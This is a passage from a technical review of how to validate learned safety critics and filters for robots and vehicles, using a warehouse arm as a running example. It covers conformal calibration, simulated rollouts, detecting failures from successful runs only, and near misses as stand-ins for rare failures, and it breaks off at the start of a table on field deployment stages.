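### Results with 15 photographs and 10 proteins

Neither paper tests its method on a safety critic. The main experiments are on image labelling, where the goal is a short list of labels that contains the right one 95% of the time. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues used 15 real photographs and 1,000 generated images. A 95% target requires at least 19 real examples, so calibration on the photographs alone put all 30 possible labels on every list. Calibration on the generated images alone missed the target for some kinds of picture. SPI gave shorter lists and stayed within its theoretical limits. In a separate test on medical spending, with 15 people per age group and 1,000 from an earlier survey as the "synthetic" data, SPI came close to its 90% target.

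The GESPI experiments show how hard it is to judge synthetic data by eye. The generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked good, but calibrating on them alone gave lists that contained the right label only about 60% of the time. The generated pictures of magpies were useful. Calibrating on 15 real photographs with a 7% error level gave coverage as low as 60% in some runs, while GESPI's coverage, with a 5% target and a tolerance of two percentage points, stayed close to 95%.

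Another experiment used AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It aimed to withhold enough of each prediction that the badly wrong parts left in would average at most 5% of the protein, or 10% in the worst case. The calibration data were 10 proteins with known shapes and about 1,000 related ones with only predicted shapes. For one protein, calibrating on the 10 known shapes alone meant withholding the entire prediction. GESPI withheld 85.6% of it, and the badly wrong parts it accepted made up about 7% of the protein.

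Bashari and colleagues suggest first checking whether the synthetic and real error rates differ significantly, and ignoring the synthetic data if they do. With only 30 real failures, this check will detect only a large difference. Both methods also assume that the real failures are exchangeable with the next case, and adding simulated data does not make the warehouse team's 30 failures more representative of the current arm.

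### Certificates from simulated rollouts

Another approach is to test the whole filtered system in simulation and bound how often it fails. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this for a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. Tabbara and colleagues trained five margin critics that differed only in their random starting weights, each with its own safety controller. From 10,000 calibration states, they measured how far each critic overestimated the margin its controller could maintain. The filter subtracts a conformal allowance for this error from each critic's estimate, and takes over from the ordinary controller when all five corrected margins for the next state are zero or less.

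The allowance does not guarantee safety by itself. Changing the threshold changes which states the car visits, so the calibration states may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones. One critic had such a large allowance that it took over very often, including in states unlike those its safety controller had trained on. With that critic, the car crashed or left the road in 22% of 50 trials, compared with 2% for the best critic, 4% for all five together, and 46% for the ordinary controller alone.

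Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They fix the filter, run N new trajectories from random starting states and count the k that fail. In their theorem, the probability of a safe trajectory follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With two failures in 50 trials, the 5th percentile of this distribution is 87.9%, so the failure rate is at most 12.1% with 95% confidence. In their proof, they choose the conformal error level after counting the failures, which the standard theorem does not allow, but an exact binomial calculation gives the same limit.

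This certificate holds for the dynamics and starting-state distribution used in the rollouts. Tabbara and colleagues tested and deployed their filter in the same simulator, so their test and deployment dynamics were the same. If the warehouse team ran 10,000 rollouts in its simulator without a failure, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate there was below 0.03%. The real failure rate could be higher by as much as the total variation distance between simulated and real trajectories. More simulated rollouts would not reduce that distance, though paired runs would give some evidence about it. Rollouts on the real arm would avoid the problem, but the simulator was meant to replace them.

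### A filter that adapts to its own errors

Adaptive conformal inference does not require exchangeability. It adjusts the error allowance after every prediction so that the long-run error rate approaches the target even when conditions change. Each adjustment requires the correct answer for that prediction, and Dolgov points out that a spacecraft in orbit has nobody to supply it.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, get around this by letting the critic supply the answer itself. Their method, ACoFi, uses a margin critic, for which higher values are safer. The critic predicts the value of the next action, and one step later the method computes a new value from the current margin and the critic's score for the state actually reached. If the prediction was too high by more than the current allowance q, that counts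 as an error. The method then updates its working error level:

α_next = α_now + λ(α − err)

where err is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05, as in their first experiment, an error lowers the level by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01. A lower level means a larger q, so the filter takes over earlier.

If the working level starts at the target, the observed error rate after 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. The ordinary controller's actions therefore lead to states that the critic scores below a chosen safety margin in at most about that share of all steps. This bound applies only to the critic's own score for the next state. Huriot and colleagues state that the method does not certify the backup controller as safe. They expect the method to help because errors in the critic's values should tend to occur alongside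 real changes in safety.

The evaluation of ACoFi also relies on the critic. A step counted as unsafe when the critic's learned value was negative, and neither results table reports collisions. In a simulated driving task with obstacles, unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 140 with a fixed threshold to 36 with ACoFi at a target of 0.2, while the car reached about as many goals. This drop shows that the car spent fewer steps in states the critic scored as unsafe, which could happen whether or not the critic was right.

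To see the difference, suppose the arm lifts a wet box, and its critic cannot tell wet cardboard from dry and gives the lift a comfortable margin at every step. Each prediction agrees with the next, so the method records no errors, raises its working level and reduces the allowance. If the margin comes from a sensor that detects a falling parcel, the method will record an error only when the bottom gives way and the parcel is already lost.

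## What safe real trajectories can and cannot show

The warehouse team has only 30 failures, but it also has 5,000 logged episodes in which the current arm did its real job without failing. Several robotics groups calibrate failure detectors using only successes like these. The detector learns what a successful run looks like and raises an alarm when a run departs from it.

### A band around successful runs

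The detector needs a score for how unusual each moment is, such as the error of a network that predicts what the camera will see next. In the simplest version, the team scores n held-out successes and keeps the highest score from each. For a target false-alarm rate α, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of these peaks, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successes and a 5% target, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest peak. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the same rank argument as for failures limits the chance that it ever exceeds the threshold to α.

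A constant threshold works badly if some phases of a task, such as grasping, always give higher scores than others. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore let the threshold change over time. Their system, FAIL-Detect, splits the successes into two groups. The first group supplies an average score μ_t and a scale s_t for each time step t. For each run in the second group, the system finds the largest deviation from the average, in units of s_t. It takes a high quantile h of these deviations and raises an alarm when the score exceeds

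μ_t + h · s_t

With h = 3, the alarm level is 3.5 at a quiet step where the average is 2 and the scale is 0.5. At a noisier step where the average is 4 and the scale is 1.5, it is 8.5. Each run contributes a single number, so only whole runs have to be exchangeable, not the steps within them.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) builds a similar band but leaves out the n + 1 correction, so it treats its error level as approximate. The correction matters when runs are scarce. On real robots, FAIL-Detect used between 12 and 23 successful runs to set the width of its band, but its 5% target requires at least 19. With 12 runs, even setting the width to the largest deviation supports only a 7.7% bound.

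The warehouse team, by contrast, has 5,000 successes. With a 1% target, its threshold would be the 50th-highest peak, and the true false-alarm rate would almost certainly lie between 0.6% and 1.4%. This range holds only while conditions stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the things that weaken the guarantee.

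### Equal false alarms, unequal misses

The bound does not cover misses, because its calculation includes no failures. A detector that scores runs at random also meets a 5% false-alarm target, but it misses about 95% of failures.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show how much the miss rate can vary among serious detectors. They tested four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot, and calibrated each detector on 19 successes per task with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The four detectors below each raised false alarms in 2 of 80 new successes.

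| What the score measures | Failures detected |
|---|---|
| How unusual the outcome is, given recent images and commands | 306 of 320 (96%) |
| How unusual the current observation is | 198 of 320 (62%) |
| How badly a network trained on familiar observations handles the current one | 135 of 320 (42%) |
| How much three copies of the policy disagree | 103 of 320 (32%) |

A team with only the 80 successes could not have told these detectors apart. Even the results on the 320 failures overstate how well the best detector catches failures that the policy produces by itself, because the researchers staged 230 of the 320, for instance by forcing the gripper open. The detector missed 3 of the staged failures (1.3%) and 11 of the other 90 (12.2%).

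Some designs reduce false alarms in a way that can add misses but never remove them. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. The false-alarm bound for either score still holds for the combined alarm. But the combined alarm misses every failure that either score misses, so at the same thresholds its miss rate is at least as high as that of either score alone. The researchers accept this because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes, and the combination was more accurate overall in their tests.

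### Two worlds with the same log

A better score can lower the miss rate, but no method can derive a useful bound on that rate from safe data alone. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example always brakes gently from 10 m/s and starts at least 17 m from the obstacle. Its log would then be the same on roads with friction coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, even though the real boundary is 6.4 m from the obstacle on the first and 8.5 m on the second. Any procedure that uses only the log must build the same critic for both roads, however many gentle stops the log contains. If that critic accepts full-speed states 7.5 m from the obstacle, it misses hazards on the slippery road, and if it rejects them, it raises false alarms on the other.

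The argument works for any rule that turns a safe log into a critic. Suppose the critic accepts some situations outside the log and rejects others. In one world, the only hazards are situations it rejects, so its miss rate is zero. In another, the only hazards are situations outside the log that it accepts, so its miss rate is 100%. The safe data are equally likely in both worlds, so the team cannot use them to tell which world it is in, and any upper bound on the miss rate that holds in both must be 100%.

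Rejecting everything outside the log would avoid this, but the vehicle could then never brake harder than it had before. The critic would also still miss hazards that look familiar, such as a wet box that may look like a dry one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection of unfamiliar data is impossible in general when it overlaps with familiar data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no learning guarantee for such detectors holds for every distribution. A team therefore has to make some assumption about its hazards, such as that runs look unusual before they fail, and it needs real failures to test that assumption.

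Safe data can show that a boundary is too cautious, but not that it is too lax. The gentle stops in the log show that the friction is at least 0.31, so the real boundary at 10 m/s is at most 16.7 m from the obstacle. One successful hard stop from 9 m at that speed would lower this limit to 9 m.

### How well FAIL-Detect works

In practice, failing runs often look unusual. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks, including fitting a square nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They also tested a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or picked up a fallen cup and wiped up the spill. Their most consistent score came from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. A new observation that lands far from the centre of that distribution is probably unfamiliar.

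They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. It was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, where guessing would give 50%. If the false-alarm rate had been exactly 5%, a detector with 76% balanced accuracy would have caught only 57% of failures. The two figures are also averages of the best score in each setting, and a team without failures would not know which score to pick.

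The false-alarm bound no longer held when the researchers changed the scene on the real robot, for example by crumpling the towel and adding a blue spatula. With bands calibrated on the usual scene, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every success. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues note that successful runs in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. They also calibrated separate bands for each scene, but this requires successful runs from every new scene.

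*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a later test. FAIL-Detect's best score flagged 42% of successful runs, while the paper's new score, which measures disagreement between two copies of the policy, flagged 19%. Balanced accuracy was 64% for FAIL-Detect's score and 72% for the new one. If these figures cover the same runs, FAIL-Detect's score missed about 30% of failures and the new one about 37%, so the new score was more accurate overall only because it raised far fewer false alarms.

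### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A safety filter can steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as raise an alarm. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter, UNISafe, built on a world model. Several small networks predict the world model's next latent, and the filter measures how much they disagree. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the transition as a failure. It then computes its safety margins as usual, so it also avoids states that would inevitably lead the robot into unfamiliar ones.

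The researchers set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration. They compute the 95th percentile of the disagreement within each held-out trajectory, then use these values to choose a threshold that the same percentile has at most a 5% chance of exceeding in another familiar trajectory. This guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it accepts a hazard.

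In a simulated driving task, the researchers trained the system on 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the failure region. Compared with the exact boundary, its filter accepted 4.9% of unsafe states and rejected 6.9% of safe ones. These error rates are low for a system that had seen no failures, but in this task every unsafe state was also unfamiliar. In a second driving task, the area outside the map was unfamiliar but safe. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty for unfamiliarity there, so that the filter would not avoid the area.

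UNISafe also helped when the training data included failures. A simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure, and in 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe also left 8% of runs unfinished, up from 1%. A version of UNISafe trained only on successes failed in 28% of runs, but it also had half as many training trajectories. On a real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with the earlier filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

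Disagreement among the networks is a poor warning when they all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low throughout the zone, and UNISafe failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. This is the two-worlds problem in practice, because the training data were the same whether or not the zone existed.

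Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes one step later. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. The method works if the error rises before the danger arises, which may not happen with a wet box.

### Predicted failures against observed ones

A log without failures can still contradict a critic that outputs failure probabilities. For each of the 5,000 episodes, the warehouse team records the probability of failure that the critic gives at the start, then adds these up to get the number of failures the critic predicts. If episodes are independent and the predictions are right, the chance of seeing no failures is at most

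e^(−predicted number of failures)

however the risk is spread among the episodes. If the predictions average 0.2%, the critic predicts 10 failures, and the chance of seeing none is 0.00005. The critic almost certainly overstates the risk. If they average 0.01%, it predicts 0.5 failures. The chance of seeing none is then 61%, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

The team can reject a critic at the usual 5% level only if it predicts at least about three failures across the log, an average probability of 0.06% per episode. That is six times the arm's assumed hazard rate, so the test will usually miss smaller overestimates. It cannot detect understated risk at all, because a critic that gives every episode a failure probability of zero fits a log without failures perfectly.

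The team should use one prediction per episode, because the scores at successive steps all estimate the risk of the same failure. Adding up 100 steps at 0.2% each would turn a 0.2% risk into 20%. The discount in a critic like SQRL matters less, because it only lowers the scores. If the discounted scores add up to 10 across episodes, the critic predicts at least 10 failures.

The log also has to be complete. Suppose a critic correctly predicts that 0.2% of episodes fail. About 10 of 5,010 episodes will then be failures, and if someone deletes them, the remaining 5,000 will seem to refute the critic. The episodes used to calibrate FAIL-Detect are unsuitable for this test for the same reason, because they are all successes, although successes are enough to calibrate a band. Similarly, if operators stopped the arm just before 10 collisions, the log would show no failures even though the critic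 had been right.

It also matters whether episodes fail independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the gripper is worn, and the critic cannot detect the wear. A worn gripper fails in 1% of episodes, and a good one never fails. The critic's predicted failure rate of 0.2% is then correct on average, but because the same gripper handles every parcel, the chance of a log without failures is at least 80%, however long the log is.

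### Boundaries drawn too tightly

To find out where a critic is too cautious, the team can run it over the log and list the actions it would have rejected, all of which the arm carried out without a failure. If the critic would have interrupted 400 of the 5,000 episodes, its false-alarm rate is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 9%.

One safe outcome proves little, since an action with a 30% chance of dropping the parcel succeeds 70% of the time. Many safe outcomes for the same kind of action are more convincing. If the critic rejected 150 independent lifts of heavy parcels to the top shelf and all ended safely, the failure rate for such lifts is at most 2% with 95% confidence, so the critic's boundary is too tight for them.

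Cautious training can raise a critic's predicted risk even in safe areas. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared critics with the true risk map of a simulated driving task. An ordinary critic underestimated the size of the hazards, while the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues raised the predicted risk across the whole map. Bethell and colleagues instead add caution mainly where the critic is uncertain or already predicts high risk. In their simulated tasks, this method reduced safety violations by about 40% and mostly earned higher rewards.

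Loosening the threshold is much easier than retraining, but it can reduce false alarms at the expense of missing more failures. Seo and colleagues varied UNISafe's disagreement threshold in the first driving task, where they knew the exact boundary.

| Disagreement threshold | Safe states rejected | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| Calibrated | 6.9% | 4.9% |
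| Raised by 0.3 | 1.3% | 56.1% |

A team with only safe data would see just the middle column. Raising the threshold would look like a clear improvement because false alarms would fall by four-fifths, but the filter would now accept more than half of the unsafe states.

Some trade-offs between false alarms and misses are unavoidable. If a filter's latent representation does not distinguish a safe state from a hazardous one, as happened in the maze that Mootz and colleagues tested, then removing the false alarm on the safe state makes the filter miss the hazardous one. A log without failures shows only that the false alarm is gone.

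The warehouse team can check for this damage using its 30 held-out failures, provided it chose the new threshold using only the safe log. Suppose loosening the threshold cuts interrupted episodes from 400 to 50, but the critic misses two of the 30 failures instead of none. The upper bound on its miss rate then rises from 9.5% to 19.5%.

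## Near misses as stand-ins for failures

The warehouse arm's 5,000 successful episodes include 600 near misses, twenty times the number of real failures the team has. Unlike the real failures, the near misses come from the current arm. Road-safety researchers have long studied near misses too, because crashes at any one junction are too rare to learn from quickly.

### Measuring how near

Identifying a near miss requires a measure of how close the event came to failure. The most common measure on the road is time to collision, which *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) describes as the time left until two vehicles collide if both keep their course and speed. A car 20 m behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Researchers count an event as a near miss when this time falls below a cut-off, often between 1 and 3 seconds. Where paths cross, they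 often use post-encroachment time instead, the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it.

For the arm, suppose the team measures how far each parcel slides in the gripper. A slide of more than 20 mm counts as a near miss, and at 100 mm the parcel falls. The team could use its 600 near misses in three ways:

- as substitute failure labels, by counting how many of them the critic accepts;
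- as a test of ordering, by checking that the critic's score gets worse as the margin shrinks;
- as data for extrapolation, by fitting a curve to the sizes of the slides and extending it to 100 mm.

### Near misses as failure labels

The statistics look much better with 600 labels than with 30. If the critic rejects an action in time in all 600 near misses, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.5%, compared with 9.5% for 30 labels with no misses. Conformal calibration could use a target miss rate as low as 1/601, or 0.17%.

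These bounds apply to missed near misses, not missed failures. The same is true of Luo and colleagues' driving study, which used near approaches in place of crashes. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.89 for a model of "crash occurrence risk" on a main road in Miami. It defines this risk as the probability that time to collision falls below a chosen threshold, which can happen without a crash.

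The difference between a near miss and a failure matters because, in a near miss, someone or something acted in time to prevent the failure. Seacrist (2020) defines a near crash as an event in which the driver takes evasive action to avoid a collision or leaving the road. If the recovery worked, the state may never have crossed the real boundary between safe and unsafe.

In the braking example, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a vehicle at 10 m/s needs 8.5 m to stop. Suppose a near miss is a stop with less than 1 m to spare. All the near misses begin between 8.5 and 9.5 m from the obstacle, where full braking is safe, and all the hazards for a braking vehicle begin closer than 8.5 m. A critic that learns to treat the near misses as failures will put its boundary at 9.5 m, a metre too far out. If the team labels the near misses as safe, these events show that the boundary is at most slightly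 beyond 8.5 m.

A critic judges a state together with an action, so one near miss can provide both a safe example and an unsafe one. At 9 m, braking fully is safe but carrying on is hazardous. To label the original action, the team has to work out what would have happened without the evasive action.

Using near misses as failures errs towards caution if real hazards tend to get critic scores at least as high as those of near misses. With a 1% target, the team would set its threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 600 near-miss scores. Under that condition, the average miss rate on hazards would also be at most 1%. However, the filter would interrupt almost all of the near-miss episodes, which make up 12% of the log, even though they all ended well.

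### Failures without a near miss

The argument for caution does not hold when failures occur without a near miss first. A driver who has fallen asleep takes no evasive action, so a set of near crashes defined by evasive action contains nothing like the crash that follows. The bottom of a wet box may give way without the box first sliding in the gripper, so a threshold based on sliding may miss the failure.

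The choice of measure can also hide dangerous situations. When two cars travel 10 m apart at 12 m/s, their time to collision is undefined because the gap is not closing. But if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower takes one second to react before braking equally hard, the follower needs 12 m more than the leader to stop, so it hits the leader. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, Laughter (2026) applied this kind of projection to 745,540 moments of car-following on a Chinese expressway, assuming that the follower kept its current acceleration until it reacted. Time to collision was undefined in 51% of them, and 7.6% of those led to a projected collision. A set of near misses selected by time to collision would omit all of these moments, though the collisions are hypothetical and the percentage depends on the assumed braking and reaction times.

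Comparisons of recorded near crashes with recorded crashes have had mixed results. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzen (2014) applied two statistical methods to data from the 100-car study, which recorded everyday driving. Both methods showed a severe discrepancy between near crashes and crashes in which a car struck the one ahead. However, they concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving traffic safety, so the discrepancy alone does not show that the near crashes, rather than the crashes, were misleading.

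*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Researchers rated the severity of 2,000 near crashes by hand and compared them with crashes from the same large American driving study. They found near crashes useful for modelling moderate- and high-severity events, but said that extreme crashes needed further work. McClafferty and Walker (2024) explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* that near crashes are difficult to rate because they have no impact to measure. For cyclists, Dozza writes in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes* that the relation between crashes and near crashes is still unknown.

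### Checking the order of the scores

A less demanding use of near misses is to test whether the critic's score moves in the right direction. De Gelder and colleagues take this approach because the risk of a traffic situation has no known ground truth. They check whether a risk measure follows the trends they expect.

For each near miss, the warehouse team can compare the critic's highest danger score before the slide begins with the length of the slide. Including later scores would let a critic pass just by reading a slip sensor. If score and slide length were unrelated, the rank correlation across 600 independent episodes would have a standard error of about 0.04, so a value above 0.08 would be unlikely to occur by chance. The team can repeat the test for each type of parcel. If the correlation is strong for plain cardboard but absent for glossy boxes, the critic is probably failing to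 detect whatever makes glossy boxes slip.

Like AUROC, this test depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot check the threshold.

### Extrapolating from slides to drops

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate how often near misses should turn into failures. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which independent values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is larger than y is

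P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further millimetre is as hard to reach as the last. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail. A negative ξ gives a tail that ends at σ/|ξ|, beyond which the model treats larger excesses as impossible.

The arm drops a parcel when the excess over the near-miss threshold reaches 80 mm. If σ is 10 mm and ξ is 0, the chance that a near miss becomes a drop is e^(−8), or 0.034%, so the team should expect 0.2 drops among 600 near misses. The table shows how much this chance depends on ξ.

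| ξ | Expected slides past 40 mm of excess | Expected drops | Chance of a log without drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 5 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 11 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.08 | 19 | 1.2 | 29% |

The expected number of drops varies by a factor of about 700 across the three values of ξ, yet these values are hard to distinguish from the data. The standard error of a fitted ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.04 for 600 independent near misses when ξ is close to zero. The 95% interval around an estimate of zero therefore runs from about −0.08 to 0.08. The log has no drops, which is unsurprising under any of the three values.

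Holding σ at 10 mm overstates the spread somewhat, because a fit with a larger ξ usually has a smaller σ. If the team refits σ for each ξ, σ is about 9.2 mm at ξ = 0.08 and 10.8 mm at ξ = −0.08. The expected number of drops then ranges from 0.008 to 0.8, still a factor of 100. To measure ξ to within 0.01, the team would need about 38,000 near misses. Collecting them at the current rate would take 320,000 episodes, during which the arm would produce about 13 real drops even if ξ = 0.

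All of these figures assume that the same curve continues to the point of failure. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) states this as an assumption that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. But a parcel might slide steadily for 60 mm and then suddenly tip out of the gripper, which could not be predicted from slides of 30 or 40 mm. De Gelder and colleagues add that a fitted tail does not account for changes in the driver's behaviour. Similarly, near misses from the unfiltered arm reflect a policy that will change when the team switches on the filter.

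The expected number of drops also describes only the arm's performance. To estimate the critic's miss rate, the team would have to extrapolate separately for the near misses it accepts and those it rejects. Suppose the critic accepts 150 with an average excess of 8 mm and rejects 450 with an average of 10.7 mm. With ξ = 0 in both groups, the expected numbers of drops are 0.007 and 0.25, which implies a miss rate of about 3%. But with only 150 near misses, the 95% interval for ξ extends to 0.16. If ξ is 0.16 in the accepted group and σ is refitted to 6.7 mm, that group's expected number of drops rises to 0.19 and the miss rate to 43%.

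### Estimates compared with crashes

Road-safety researchers have compared such extrapolations with actual collisions in a few settings. In a driving simulator study by Cavadas and colleagues, 100 people completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres and had 9 head-on collisions. The researchers excluded the collisions and fitted an extreme value model to the 463 manoeuvres that ended with a time to collision with the oncoming car below 1.5 seconds. The model estimated a collision probability of 1.95%, while the observed rate was 9 in 472, or 1.91%.

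The model's estimate is remarkably close to the observed rate, but this is partly luck. With only nine collisions, the interval around the observed rate runs from 0.7% to 3.1%. The published interval for the model's estimate, 1.92% to 1.98%, includes only the random error of a million simulated draws, not the uncertainty in ξ. Moving ξ up or down by two standard errors, with the other parameters fixed, gives estimates from about 0.8% to 3.6%. The researchers also looked at the observed collision rate when they compared cut-offs and methods. A generalized Pareto fit to the same head-on data gave estimates far from that rate.

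Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, estimated crash rates at five junctions in Leeds from simulated near misses and compared them with police records. They simulated traffic with a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recordings, then fitted generalized Pareto tails to the near misses. The estimated crash rate fell within the 95% interval of the recorded rate at all five junctions when they fitted each of five simulated hours separately and averaged the results, but at only three when they pooled the hours.

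These intervals are wide because each junction had between one and eight crashes in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The estimates scale up a weekday rush hour to every hour of the year, which should make them too high. The formula as printed omits the number of near misses past the threshold, which should make the estimates too low. The published parameters seem to give estimates of the published size only when that number is left out.

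The simulator's crashes were far less realistic than its near misses. It produced none at three of the junctions. At the other two, its crashes scaled up to 1,752 and 47,304 a year, while the police had recorded 0.67 and 2.67. The 1,752 figure is extrapolated from a single crash in five simulated hours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. For a team that trains a critic on synthetic failures, this means that a generator can produce realistic near misses but unrealistic failures.

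The largest discrepancy comes from Dhaka. In *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025) filmed nine junctions for two hours each and measured the post-encroachment time between vehicles and pedestrians. Their best-fitting model estimated 388,392 crashes using the standard extreme value formula, whereas police had recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes at those junctions in five years.

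The researchers argue that close passes are routine in Dhaka and do not mean the same thing there as elsewhere. They therefore subtracted the average risk plus 1.45 standard deviations from the risk in each traffic-light cycle and counted only the remainder. The same model then estimated 41 crashes, close to the recorded number. But they chose 1.45 themselves and advise others to recalibrate it for each location. With the same adjustment, six other versions of the model estimated between 0 and 698 crashes. A good fit to near misses did not guarantee a good crash estimate. One of the six versions fitted the near misses almost as well as the best model, scoring 7,064 against 7,062 on a measure where lower is better, yet it estimated 566 crashes instead of 41.

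### Models built on self-driving cars' sensor data

Self-driving cars record the movements of every vehicle around them, which gives researchers many near misses in little time. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used 20-second recordings from Waymo's cars at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They took the smallest time to collision for each pair of vehicles that came within 3 seconds of colliding, which gave 45 to 108 near misses per site. Their Bayesian models let the distribution of these times vary between sites and with the vehicles' speeds and accelerations.

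Waymo had removed locations and dates from the data, so the researchers could not compare their estimates with crash records. They tested the models on held-out near misses instead. Across the six sites, the models predicted 83 near misses with a time to collision below 0.9 seconds, and 76 occurred. They predicted 22 below 0.5 seconds, where 15 occurred, and 4.8 below 0.2 seconds, where 2 occurred. The last counts are small, but the relative error grew as the near misses got closer to being crashes.

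The Phoenix results also show how much the tail depends on the model. Without speeds and accelerations, ξ was −0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the tail had a definite end. After the researchers added them, ξ was about 0.02, so the tail had no end. The two values describe different things, since the second applies to vehicles at a given speed and acceleration. But a team couldn't tell from a standard deviation of 0.07 that a reasonable change to the model could move ξ by eight times as much. In the later Miami study, letting some effects vary between junctions moved the average ξ for vehicle-to-vehicle near misses from −0.31 to −0.68.

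### Ranking risk and measuring it

In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking the severity of events but not for measuring absolute risk. Many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree on which value indicates danger. They also object that extreme value theory relies on hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the tail. The criticism comes partly from insiders, since Anis, Zhou and Lord, who built the Miami model, are co-authors.

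Defenders of near-miss measures reply that many poor results come from using the wrong measure or leaving out relevant conditions. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources and finds no measure that suits every situation. Ordinary time to collision works for one car following another, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. Post-encroachment time suits pedestrians, but it is known only after the event, so a filter cannot act on it. Measures based only on other vehicles miss close approaches to kerbs and medians, which the Miami study also counted.

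Some evidence supports including more conditions. In the overtaking experiment, adding the road's curvature, the speed of the car ahead and the driver's sex improved the fit, and the resulting estimate was close to the observed collision rate. In the Waymo data, the models that included vehicle movements and differences between sites fitted 6% to 11% better by the researchers' measure. But most of this evidence shows only a closer fit to near misses, and in Dhaka two models that fitted near misses almost equally well gave crash estimates that differed by a factor of 14. The argument for including more conditions is convincing for ranking, but much less so for estimating the number of failures.

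Using a separate, better measure for each type of failure also splits the data. If the warehouse team used slides for drops, clearance for collisions and some sign of sagging for burst boxes, and had 200 near misses for each, the standard error of each ξ would rise from 0.04 to about 0.07.

The team can at least find out which failures a measure covers by checking whether, in each of its 30 real failures, the parcel slid more than 20 mm while the arm could still have saved it. If this happened in all 20 slips but in none of the 7 collisions or 3 burst boxes, the measure would cover 67% of the recorded failures, with a 95% interval of 47% to 83%. The 600 near misses would then provide no information about collisions or burst boxes.

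## Running the critic in the field and judging its decisions

The warehouse team's evidence so far comes from simulations and recordings. The team can also run the critic on the working arm, usually in stages that give the critic more control as the evidence improves. Each of the critic's decisions is a miss, a false alarm, a correct pass of a safe action or a correct stop of a hazardous one.

### Four stages of authority

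| Stage | What the log holds | Outcomes visible directly | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
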